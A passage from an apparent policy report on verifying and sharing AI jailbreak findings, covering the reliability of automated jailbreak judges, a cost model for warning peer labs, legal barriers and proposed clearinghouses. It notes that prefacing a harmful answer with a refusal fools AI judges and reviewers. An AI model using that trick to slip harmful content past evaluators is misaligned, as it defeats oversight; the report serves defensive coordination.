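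Because expert review is slow and expensive, researchers mostly let an AI model or a trained classifier decide whether a jailbreak worked. These judges often count too many successes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that one automated judge had marked as harmful, and rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages, but its description of the scores agrees with the counts.) The labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would fail, so specialists who checked the instructions would presumably have rejected more.

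Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a judge's mistakes. Best-of-N, for example, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack based on the judge's scores, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false positives. A jailbreak found by automated search therefore deserves more suspicion than one from a person who has read the answer.

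Checking whether answers are correct also lowers the count of successful jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues re-examined samples of answers that four public datasets list as successful. Their checker rejected 22%, 35% and 51% of the answers from three of the datasets, and none from the fourth. These rejections show that two scoring methods disagree, but they don't prove that the datasets are wrong. The checker also makes many mistakes, and accepted 42% of a set of deliberately wrong answers written by models. The five other methods they tried accepted between 57% and 96% of that set.

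Some judges do much better. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them with human labels. The best one, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It mistook only 3.9% of failed jailbreaks for successful ones in one dataset and 5.8% in the other. Even at the lower rate, most alarms would be false if real jailbreaks were rare. If a developer screened 10,000 answers and 100 were real jailbreaks, a 3.9% error rate would add about 390 false alarms, so roughly four alarms in five would be false.

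The studies seem to disagree about how accurate the judges are. A classifier from the HarmBench project agreed with people on 88% of answers in one of Mu's datasets, and *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports 90% agreement for it. In some of Schwinn and colleagues' tests, it agreed with people only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The most likely explanation is that Schwinn and colleagues used only answers that another judge had already flagged, which excluded the easy refusals. Incoming jailbreak reports are more like those answers, because somebody already believes that the jailbreak worked. The low figure is therefore the better guide to how well a classifier would check such reports, although the answers came from small and medium-sized open models that are now dated.

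Judges miss real jailbreaks as well. Gao prompted three small AI models to act as judges, and they caught between 6% and 65% of the answers that people considered harmful. Adding one sentence of refusal before a harmful answer reversed 39% to 88% of their correct verdicts. The added refusal also fooled a human reviewer twice. About a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks in a sample Franco read opened with a refusal or an educational framing and then supplied what the user wanted, so a reviewer who reads only the first lines will dismiss them.

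Using several judges helps, but their agreement isn't conclusive. Franco counted a jailbreak only if four of five AI judges from different companies agreed. Depending on the model and the attack, between 15.5% and 93.8% of the apparent successes met that standard. The model that looked weakest also changed with the voting rule, from Opus 4.8 when one vote was enough to Fable 5.1 when four were required. Schwinn and colleagues found some requests on which judges were almost unanimous but consistently wrong.

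A better way to save expert time is to do some of the work in advance. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* that AI judges overestimated success when they had no reference answer. For biology, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five fixed questions, and a single prompt had to get the model to answer them from a fresh conversation without triggering moderation. When the questions are fixed, experts can decide beforehand what a dangerous answer to each would contain, and a less specialised reviewer can then do much of the checking.

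### When to warn first

Suppose Alder has a possible jailbreak and can either warn Birch and its other peers now or check first. Four quantities matter:

- *p*, the chance that the finding is real
- *h*, the harm per day that a warning would prevent
- *d*, the number of days that checking takes
- *c*, the cost of a false alarm

If the finding is real, checking first allows *h* × *d* of harm that a warning would have prevented. If it is false, warning first wastes *c*. Alder should therefore warn first when *p* × *h* × *d* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*.

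Suppose an automated search found the jailbreak and nobody has read the answers, so Alder puts *p* at 20%, close to the share that people confirmed in Schwinn and colleagues' data. If the jailbreak is real, a warning would prevent $50,000 of harm a day. A full check takes three days. A false alarm costs $30,000, mostly for staff time and for innocent requests that the peers' hurried filters would block. On average, checking first costs 0.2 × $50,000 × 3, or $30,000, while warning first costs 0.8 × $30,000, or $24,000. Alder should therefore warn first, though the margin is small. If checking took less than 2.4 days, it should check first.

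With these costs and a three-day check, Alder should warn first whenever *p* is above 17%. Spending an hour trying to reproduce the jailbreak is almost always worthwhile, because the delay is short and the result can move *p* well above or below that threshold. The chance that the jailbreak works on the peers' models matters just as much. If that chance is only one in five, the average harm prevented falls to $10,000 a day and the threshold rises to 50%.

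If a finding is so grave that a warning would prevent $1 million of expected harm a day, the threshold is only about 1%. At a *p* of 20%, Alder should warn before checking if the check would take more than about three hours.

The simple rule ignores the errors described above because it assumes that a check is always right. Suppose Alder can finish a check in two days, so the rule favours checking. The check recognises 80% of real jailbreaks and wrongly confirms 10% of false ones. If Alder wrongly dismisses a real jailbreak, it never sends a warning, and its peers lose the whole head start. Losing the nine-day head start from the earlier model results in $450,000 of harm.

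Checking first now costs $34,000 on average, with $16,000 from delayed warnings about real jailbreaks (0.2 × 0.8 × $100,000) and $18,000 from missed jailbreaks (0.2 × 0.2 × $450,000). It saves only $21,600 by avoiding 90% of the false alarms, so Alder should warn first after all. This assumes that the peers start work on a fix when the warning arrives, and don't undo it if Alder later withdraws the warning by mistake. An unreliable check is therefore a reason to warn sooner, at least when a missed jailbreak costs much more than a false alarm.

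The harm from a false alarm is the easiest factor to underestimate. Recipients will give less attention to the sender's next warning. If the finding concerns misuse, an innocent customer can also lose accounts at several companies at once. The harm is greatest when the recipient can impose legal restrictions on a model, as the US government did with Fable 5 while the finding's severity was still disputed. Alder might reasonably warn Birch before warning a government with that power, unless the finding is grave.

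### A short notice and then a full report

Alder can send a provisional notice before its report is finished, clearly marked as unconfirmed. It can then follow up with a fuller notice.

| | Provisional notice | Fuller report |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Within hours, after a quick attempt to reproduce the jailbreak | When the experts have finished |
| Contents | Models and versions affected, type of harm, how often the jailbreak worked, whether it is public or in use | Whether the answers are correct, what they add to existing tools, severity grade, likely cause |
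| What the recipient does | Tries the jailbreak on its own models and searches its records | Keeps, improves or removes any temporary fix |
| Status | Unconfirmed | Confirms, corrects or withdraws the notice |

The main advantage is that a false alarm costs less, perhaps $6,000 instead of $30,000 if the peers only run a few tests and search their records. In the three-day example, this lowers the threshold for warning first from 17% to about 4%. But a recipient that does nothing until the fuller report arrives gains almost nothing from the early notice, so the notice must contain enough for Birch to test its own models, usually a working example or an offer to send one securely.

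Alder could have sent Birch a provisional notice on 9 March, the day it detected the jailbreak. Birch would then have had the four days it needed for its fix before the banned user arrived on 13 March.

Outbreak reporting already works roughly like this. Countries should keep the WHO informed even before they can tell whether an event requires formal notification, and after notifying they must keep sending details such as laboratory results and case counts.

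Cyber-incident rules separate the stages more explicitly. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, companies in critical sectors must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a notification with an initial assessment within 72 hours. A final report, which includes the likely root cause, is due within a month of that notification.

This largely answers an objection from the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum warns that reporting deadlines which assume a finished root-cause analysis will produce "premature and unreliable reports" or put unrealistic burdens on companies. The Forum is right about a 24-hour deadline for a full explanation, but a provisional notice needs no explanation, because Birch can test a prompt without knowing why it works. Some provisional notices will still be wrong, so senders have to correct them promptly, and recipients shouldn't treat them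 as final.

*FLARE-AI* shows how short a first report can be. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and found that people who report flaws want a simple form, while those who receive reports want detail. Their form has six required fields and up to 30 in total. Recipients also said they need to know whether a flaw is already public, or soon will be, to decide what to handle first. Of the surveyed organisations, only Google and the security coordination centre CERT collect this information. Every provisional notice should include it, since it takes the sender only one line.

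Anthropic's plans after the Fable 5 episode put more of the checking first. For the most severe class of findings, such as a jailbreak that somebody is using to cripple a power grid, the company will begin preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. This order is sensible if confirmation takes an hour but wrong if it takes two days, because delay does the most harm with these findings.

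### Who should do the checking

The person who finds a jailbreak can reproduce it fastest, but may not be able to judge the model's answer and often has an incentive to believe the jailbreak works. OpenAI (2026), for example, now pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak under its biology programme. The affected developer knows its safeguards best and can search its records for other users of the same method, but it has an incentive to conclude that the problem is small. It can also prevent others from checking. OpenAI put all prompts, answers and findings from its GPT-5.5 programme under a non-disclosure agreement, so a participant who disagreed with the company's verdict couldn't freely take the evidence to an outside expert.

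A government institute is a good choice to check biological and chemical findings, where the necessary knowledge may be secret. Davies says the team at the UK AI Security Institute has worked on universal jailbreaks with most of the leading developers. An institute can also compare models from rival companies without gaining a commercial advantage. But developers may hesitate to send it unconfirmed findings if they expect another part of the government to act on them.

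Independent testers can make the same comparison without that problem, as FAR.AI did for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Outside checking is also already used in software. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes a programme that uses Claude to look for flaws in other people's code. Outside security firms review the findings, and the code's maintainers hear about a flaw only after somebody has validated it.

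Checking first makes sense there because an AI system can produce far more suspected flaws than maintainers have time to read, and attackers may not know about any of them. The same approach would work poorly for a jailbreak already in use. The firms' verdicts also leave some triage undone, since Anthropic counts a flaw as a true positive even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it.

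Several organizations can share this work. The finder or the affected developer can reproduce the jailbreak and send the provisional notice. Each recipient can test its own models, which it can do faster than anyone else. While the recipients work on fixes, an institute or independent body can concentrate its few specialists on checking whether the answers are correct and dangerous.

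## How do mistrust and law slow sharing down?

The clearest delays on record happen when a company gives outsiders nowhere to send a jailbreak, or doesn't reply when they send one. Companies also worry that sharing a warning could help a rival, break antitrust law, become evidence in a lawsuit or expose a user's private data. These worries probably delay some warnings, but most of the evidence for this is predictions by lawyers and industry groups.

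### What the leading developers have agreed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange findings through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). The forum's members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, after working with their experts and lawyers for about a year on its scope and legal protections, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

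Members can share vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as the people and methods behind attempts to manipulate a model; and capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help develop a weapon. The agreement is meant for large dangers to national security and public safety, so it may leave out a lot of everyday crime. For example, it isn't clear that the agreement would apply if Alder caught someone who got help with phishing emails just by claiming to have permission.

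The Frontier Model Forum says recipients may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. One is to generate training data that closes known safety gaps. Birch could therefore use a single jailbreak from Alder to retrain its filter, as Peng and colleagues did. It presumably couldn't use the jailbreak to advertise that Alder's model is weak, which should make Alder less nervous about sharing it.

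The agreement could save a lot of time because lawyers did much of their work before anyone had an urgent finding to send. In the earlier model, a five-day legal review reduced the share of spreading misuse that a warning prevented from 90% to 62%. A company whose lawyers have already approved a type of message can skip most of that review.

Nobody outside the forum can tell whether members send warnings that quickly. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged jailbreaks, security flaws and safety protocols, and had used the agreement to develop test sets for requests that could be innocent or harmful. Its May brief adds that the exchanges led to "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither document gives the number or age of the findings, the names of the companies that sent them or the time recipients took to act.

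In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked for public figures on how much members use the channel. A count would help, but dates would be more useful. A member that sends a large batch of old jailbreaks once a year would look active in a count, even though a single call on the day of discovery could prevent more harm.

The May list of members also omits every Chinese developer and SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 did badly in FAR.AI's test. The forum plans to try sharing with developers outside its membership. Until it does, a banned user can move to a company that the agreement doesn't cover.

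### Why help a rival?

A lab that warns a competitor about a jailbreak usually reveals that its own safeguards failed, and it helps fix a competing product. Alder may still call Birch, but every manager who has to approve the call has a reason to wait, at least until Alder has fixed its own model and has less to be embarrassed about.

Suppose preparing a warning costs Alder $10,000 in staff time, and the risk of bad publicity costs it another $20,000 on average. The warning saves Birch $100,000. Together, the companies gain $70,000, but Alder loses $30,000. Alder may decide to keep quiet, as a government might when it weighs the cost of reporting an outbreak.

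Sharing could also benefit Alder by making Birch more likely to send a warning in return. If that warning would also be worth $100,000 to Alder, sharing pays whenever it raises the chance of getting one by more than 30 percentage points. But jailbreaks that beat a strong model tend to work on weaker ones, while many that beat a weak model fail on stronger ones. If Alder's safeguards are much better than Birch's, a typical warning from Birch might be worth only $20,000 to Alder, and even a guaranteed warning in return would not make sharing pay. The developers whose jailbreak findings are most valuable to others may therefore have the least to gain from an exchange.

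Misuse findings should be easier to share. If Birch bans a user, that user can still open an account with Alder, however good Alder's safeguards are, so each company benefits from hearing about the other's bans.

These sums leave out the harm to victims, which a responsible company would count. They also leave out the damage to the whole industry if a jailbreak led to a disaster, which gives Alder a selfish reason to protect Birch's users. Still, competitors can fail to share even when sharing would clearly help, as the phishing research described earlier shows. No comparable measurement exists for AI developers.

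### Sharing data on model copying

Developers seem more willing to cooperate when they share an enemy. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun exchanging information through the FMF to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means prompting one model and training another on its answers, as Toner (2026) explained in US Senate testimony that month. It becomes adversarial when a competitor does it against the developer's terms of service.

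In this case, Alder gains from Birch's defences because it would also lose customers if a competitor copied Birch's model and sold a cheap version. US officials estimate that such copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars in profits a year, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). Admitting that someone copied a model is also less embarrassing than admitting that someone used it to attack a hospital. Toner notes that all three companies had already published information about copying they had detected.

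The exchange suggests the legal obstacles are manageable when companies want to share. Evidence of copying, like evidence of misuse, can include accounts and patterns of requests, and the same competitors share it. If anything, the antitrust risk seems greater, because the companies are cooperating against another competitor rather than criminals. But the privacy problem may be smaller if the accounts belong to businesses rather than individuals.

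The comparison is weak evidence about speed because Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and neither the companies nor the forum has published how long a typical warning about copying takes. It doesn't show that developers warn each other about copying within hours but about jailbreaks only after weeks.

### Researchers with nowhere to report

Researchers outside the companies have better documented the difficulties they face. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, where they have such programmes.

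Google has argued that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several fields, and refers people to the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools. One was a "thumbs-down" button with a few labels, which sent no acknowledgement and had no place to describe the method. The other was a form for reporting illegal content, which warned that Google might take no action. Some weaknesses do take a long time to fix, but the first report should still be easy to make.

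Barton-Cooper emailed a jailbreak report to SpaceXAI in October 2025 and had received only an automated reply when the article appeared on 3 August 2026, at least nine months later. This is the longest silence with known dates. SpaceXAI may have read the email and fixed the flaw without answering, so the silence doesn't prove that the jailbreak worked for nine months. But someone who reports a flaw and hears nothing can't tell whether to wait, try another contact or warn other developers.

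Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention for their findings, but most researchers don't have such contacts.

Longpre and colleagues found that many of the AI flaw researchers they talked to didn't know about existing reporting options, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. They also found that organisations rarely pass on the reports they receive, so the finder has to contact every affected developer. Eight of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed have some form of coordination with other organisations, but this evidently doesn't guarantee that a particular report reaches a competitor.

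Finding the right channel, learning whether it accepts jailbreaks and waiting for an answer cause longer delays than filling in several forms. Anthropic's form has five required fields, Google's has eight or nine and one of OpenAI's has four, so somebody who knows where to go could complete all three in an afternoon.

### Confidentiality terms

Researchers must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) to join OpenAI's or Anthropic's reward programme for biological and chemical jailbreaks. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from revealing jailbreaks outside the programme without express consent, even after the company has fixed them. OpenAI's terms, described earlier, are similarly broad. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that participants don't clearly have permission to tell another developer about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models.

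Suppose a researcher in Alder's programme finds such a jailbreak and asks Alder for permission to tell Birch. In the earlier model, if Alder takes two weeks to agree, the warning arrives on the day Birch would have noticed the misuse anyway, so it prevents nothing. A cautious researcher may not ask at all. The NDA terms are on record, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't describe a case in which an NDA held up a particular warning, so the delay is an inference.

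NDAs have a legitimate purpose, because a researcher who posts a working jailbreak before the developer fixes it could help criminals. But a ban on telling other developers does little to prevent this, because those developers also want to keep the jailbreak secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let participants notify governments and other affected developers. A company would lose very little from that change except some control over who learns that its safeguards failed.

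Anthropic already does this for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Finders don't have to sign an NDA, may tell other affected developers and can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The programme shows that a developer can accept reports without stopping finders from sharing them, though it pays nothing and so may attract fewer researchers than a paid programme would.

Strict terms may also mean that fewer people look for jailbreaks with a company's permission. When OpenAI announced its biology programme for GPT-5.5, several commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected to the NDA, including one who was interested in the subject but said the NDA was too much to ask. A few comments can't show how many skilled researchers stayed away.

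### Antitrust

US antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on, such as prices, output or which customers they will both refuse, but it doesn't forbid them to talk. A lab doesn't restrain trade by telling another lab that a certain kind of prompt gets past safety classifiers.

The legal risk comes from agreements that companies might add to the message. If Alder and Birch agreed to postpone their next models until both had a fix, they would limit what customers can buy. If they agreed to ban the same user, somebody could accuse them of a joint boycott. Alder can avoid most of this risk by sending the evidence and letting Birch decide alone how to respond.

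A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 has made antitrust a more sensitive subject for AI labs. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one.

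The suit concerns the pace of development, so it is a poor guide to how a court would treat a jailbreak warning. A lawyer who has read the complaint may still want to check every message to a competitor, which takes time. It isn't known whether the suit has delayed any warnings.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could publish guidance without waiting for Congress and include examples of messages that are safe to send. An exemption could also protect companies that used safety as an excuse to limit competition. But guidance would mainly cover what the regulators themselves intend to do. It wouldn't stop private parties from suing, and the September plaintiffs are private subscribers. Only a law would remove the risk for companies whose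 main fear is private lawsuits.

### Liability

A written warning is a dated record that somebody knew about a danger. If one lab, Alder, tells another, Birch, on 11 March that both their models will help users break into company networks, and a criminal uses the same flaw in April, a victim's lawyers could use that message against either lab. It would count against Alder if Alder had not fixed its own model by then, and against Birch if Birch had ignored the warning.

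This risk gives both companies a reason to be slow. Alder's lawyers may want to edit the message or replace it with a phone call, which is less useful if Birch needs the exact prompt. Birch's lawyers may prefer not to open a channel for reports. Legal scholars warned as early as 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because the record could help plaintiffs prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who cite this warning, suggest that it may explain some companies' silence.

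The explanation is plausible but unproven. An overloaded inbox or an indifferent company would produce the same silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite the fact that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, and later withdrew its support. This shows that at least one developer worries about liability, but not that the worry slows its handling of reports.

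Silence also has legal risks, so a lawyer who considers only the danger of creating a record is giving incomplete advice. A company's own records may show that its staff knew about a flaw, and a jury would probably think better of a developer that warned its competitors the same day than of one that told nobody.

Experts worry that uncertainty about liability is a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The article cites a November report, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Multiple experts in the report also named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders. These are expert opinions, and GAO didn't measure how long anyone waited to share information.

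### Privacy

Privacy rules should hardly slow a jailbreak warning, because a prompt rarely needs to include anything about the person who wrote it. Misuse findings are harder to share, because Birch can look for a banned user only if Alder sends something that identifies them, such as an email address, an alias or payment details. Alder's own terms may restrict this, and for users in Europe, Alder also needs a legal basis for passing on personal data.

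Somebody at Alder therefore has to read the file and remove what Birch doesn't need, including details about innocent people in the conversations. For a long investigation, this could take days. Alder can send the method at once and the account details later, but this gives the banned user more time to open a new account.

Caution has some value here, since Alder may have banned the wrong person. No one has published an example of privacy review delaying a warning between AI developers, but the companies have little reason to do so.

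### The 2015 act

Congress addressed all three legal worries for ordinary cybersecurity in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets private companies share information about cyber threats with each other and with the government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the act protects companies from antitrust and other liability for sharing in the ways it authorises, and requires them to remove personal information. According to CNAS (2026), the government can't use what companies share with it against them in regulatory proceedings or release it under freedom of information law.

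The act also helps with Birch's fear of receiving a warning. It creates no duty to act on information a company receives, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*. A victim could still argue that another law required Birch to fix a danger it knew about.

The act doesn't mention AI, so it's unclear whether it covers jailbreaks. Its definition of a "cyber threat indicator" includes a method of defeating a security control, which sounds a lot like a jailbreak. But the act protects sharing only for a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting computer systems and the information on them. The table applies that test to four findings.

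| Finding that Alder might send to Birch | Does the act seem to protect the message? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Web domains and malware from an attack on a company | Very probably | These are ordinary signs of a cyberattack |
| A jailbreak that gets help with hacking | Arguably | It defeats a safeguard, and blocking it protects computers |
| A hacker's account details | Probably, if they relate directly to the attack | Alder must remove unrelated personal information |
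| A jailbreak that gets help with biological weapons | Doubtful | The likely victims are people, not computer systems |

A court could disagree with any of these answers. If they are right, the protection is weakest for some of the most serious findings. A developer sharing a biological jailbreak would have to rely on the FMF agreement and on ordinary antitrust and liability law.

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which security companies share intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that one could make a good argument that the existing law's definitions cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should update them, for example to include distillation attacks. A good argument is useful in court, but it may not persuade a company's lawyer to approve sharing a discovery quickly.

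The act may also expire soon, as its current extension ends on 11 December 2026. Congress originally passed it for ten years, then let it lapse from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported in November that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the act for ten years but the Senate version would not. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, wants any long renewal to include limits on how officials deal with social media companies.

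On 12 November, a federal task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. It also discussed standards for how AI developers share cybersecurity information. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes no new rule or protection.

### What happened when the protection lapsed

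The act's six-week lapse in 2025 accidentally tested how much legal protection matters. Companies could still share, but the act no longer protected new exchanges. If fear of lawsuits is a major cause of delay, sharing should have fallen sharply.

Accounts of what happened differ. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) reports that Denis Calderone, chief technology officer of the security company Suzu Labs, said some organisations stopped sharing threat information entirely until they knew the protections were back. Calderone named no organisations and gave no numbers. Daniel, looking back over a year without a long-term extension, had not seen "too much change". Daniel wants Congress to renew the act, which makes this admission more credible than a claim of serious damage would have been.

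Both could be right. Companies in the Cyber Threat Alliance joined to share and have routines for it. A bank that shares occasionally and asks its lawyers each time would be much more likely to stop. A pause that lasted the whole lapse would have delayed a warning by up to six weeks. This is the closest thing to a documented case of legal fear delaying sharing, but it comes from ordinary cybersecurity and relies on one person's account.

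The 35 business groups that wrote to Congress in November argued that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the act provides. They were lobbying for the act's renewal, so they had a reason to say this.

Legal protection may not be enough to get companies to share. Automated Indicator Sharing, the federal government's own exchange, passes signs of cyberattacks between participants' computers in real time, and companies that contribute get the act's protections. Yet the Congressional Research Service describes it as sharing mainly indicators that government agencies provide. After ten years of protection, companies were still taking more from the system than they gave. They can share through other protected channels, so this doesn't show that the act failed, but removing legal risk evidently didn't make companies contribute much here. CNAS is more positive and credits the act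 with giving companies the confidence to share.

Stable rules may matter most to companies that haven't started sharing. Daniel thinks the act's uncertain status has possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Davis Wright Tremaine likewise warns in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) that lapses and short renewals make it hard for companies to plan long-term lawful sharing. The FMF's members already have an agreement and a year of practice, so another lapse might change little for them. A developer outside the forum has neither, and its lawyers could reasonably advise it to wait for Congress to act before joining.

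## What would a sharing system that reaches deployers look like?

A good system would send the working jailbreak to the few companies that can retrain a safeguard, and a short instruction to everyone else. It would send the first warnings about serious findings within a day. Nobody runs such a system yet. The US government opened a clearinghouse in July 2026, but its launch announcement covers software flaws and doesn't mention jailbreaks.

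### Who could use a warning

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers a handful of large developers. Many more companies host these developers' models or build on them. *AI Security Priorities* notes that there are few norms or channels for what the leading labs tell these firms.

A cloud host such as Amazon or Google can cancel a stolen access key, cut off a customer and search its own records for a pattern, but it may get the developer's fix late. On 1 July, Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own products first and promised to re-enable it on the three big clouds "as quickly as possible". A new classifier could also reach the clouds late.

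A firm that builds on a hosted model usually gets the developer's fix without doing anything. A warning helps it in the days before the fix exists, particularly if its product has features that can run code or change live systems. The tutoring company that builds on Birch's model could switch off such features for new accounts and keep its logs longer. It doesn't need the jailbreak itself, because it can't retrain Birch's classifier.

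A small developer with no classifier to retrain would gain most from a filter that someone else has built and tested, or from the examples used to train one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a central body could securely host such examples for all developers.

Foreign developers can do whatever domestic ones of the same size can. Chinese companies are outside the forum, and American labs that suspect Chinese rivals of copying their models may not want to help them. Withholding a jailbreak that helps with weapons is short-sighted, though, because the victims could be anywhere.

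Open-weight models are the hardest case, because no fix will reach copies people have already downloaded. Apart from companies that host these models, the most useful people to warn are the likely victims. Open models trail the leading labs' models by a few months, according to the newsletter Control Plane. So telling hospitals and banks about a jailbreak that reveals a new hacking ability in Alder's model also gives them a few months' notice of what unguarded open models may soon do.

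These companies need different kinds of information. An indicator is a sign to search for, such as a web domain, an alias or a pattern of requests. A tested fix is a filter or setting that already works against the jailbreak, and the method is the jailbreak itself.

| Recipient | What it can do | What to send |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Retrain a classifier, search its records, ban users | The method, with a working example |
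| Small developer | The same, if it has a classifier | A tested fix, and the method if it can repair its model quickly |
| Cloud host | Cancel keys, search customer records, install the developer's fix | Indicators at once, then the tested fix |
| Firm building on a hosted model | Switch off a feature, restrict new accounts, keep logs | A plain instruction |
| Host of an open-weight model | Put a filter in front of the model | A tested fix |
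| Likely victim | Strengthen its defences | The kind of attack to expect |

Indicators and fixes are safer to share than the jailbreak method, but they still carry some risk. An indicator specific enough to find the jailbreak in a log can give clues about how it works, and someone with a copy of a filter can test new prompts against it in private.

### The proposals

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled software flaws since 1988. CERT/CC takes in reports, arranges fixes with every affected company and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out, so no single company can hide a flaw. The AI version would accept reports all year, check who is submitting them, and grade each jailbreak on a scale that all the leading labs helped write. It would then tell every affected lab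 and the relevant government bodies at the same time.

Simultaneous notice is the best part of the plan because no lab gets a commercial head start and the finder doesn't have to contact each one. But the notice would go only to labs and governments, so a cloud host or the tutoring company wouldn't hear about a jailbreak unless a lab passed the warning on. The labs would also fund the rewards for finders. This is fair, but if a few companies paid for the whole clearinghouse, it might hesitate to publish figures that embarrassed one of them. Fixing contributions for several years would make that less likely.

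Longpre and colleagues have built an early version of FLARE-AI, a reporting form. A finder fills it in once and chooses recipients from dozens of developers, agencies, databases and coordinators, and the software sends the report to each one chosen. If the finder names a model, the software adds the relevant recipients. Reports can go straight into CERT/CC's process for coordinating fixes. FLARE-AI leaves grading and embargoes to the recipients.

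The software keeps no copies, so it holds no central collection of unfixed jailbreaks for thieves to steal. But it also has no record of whether a recipient acted or how long that took. Longpre and colleagues also warn that small developers may find it harder than large ones to connect their systems to the software.

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, criticise the plan because it covers the critical industries that use AI but leaves out the companies that develop it. Their version would bring together five leading developers, four cloud companies and four national security agencies. They are right to include developers, since a hospital can't retrain a model. But their list leaves out hospitals, and also small software firms that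 build on someone else's model.

*AI Security Priorities* also favours such a centre. It suggests membership fees, different levels of access, and possibly a duty to report incidents in return for the benefits of membership. These conditions suit large labs but would keep out many small deployers, which have little to report and mostly need to receive instructions. The agenda also calls for members to share near misses. Three of its writers work at Irregular, which notified its clients 7 to 13 weeks after the break-ins during its tests, so any duty to report should include a deadline.

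The fourth proposal is already running. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the US Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that volunteer. It is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm those found, and help decide which to patch first, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, objected that the order did not explain how defenders would learn of the flaws.

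The government announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank flaws. The Treasury manages it with help from CISA and other agencies, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute helped build the platform. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes software that CISA and the Treasury launched in August to screen incoming reports. The software works inside the system CISA already uses to coordinate fixes, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

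It is too early to say how well Gold Eagle works. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown, although the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't order companies to fix flaws, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The think tank FDD (2026) expects companies to hold back unless Congress gives them legal protection, and warns that the government has too few people who can judge which flaws matter most. According to The Record, Gold Eagle also relies on the 2015 information-sharing act, which could disrupt the programme if it lapses again.

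| | Intake | Grading | Recipients | Embargo | Funding |
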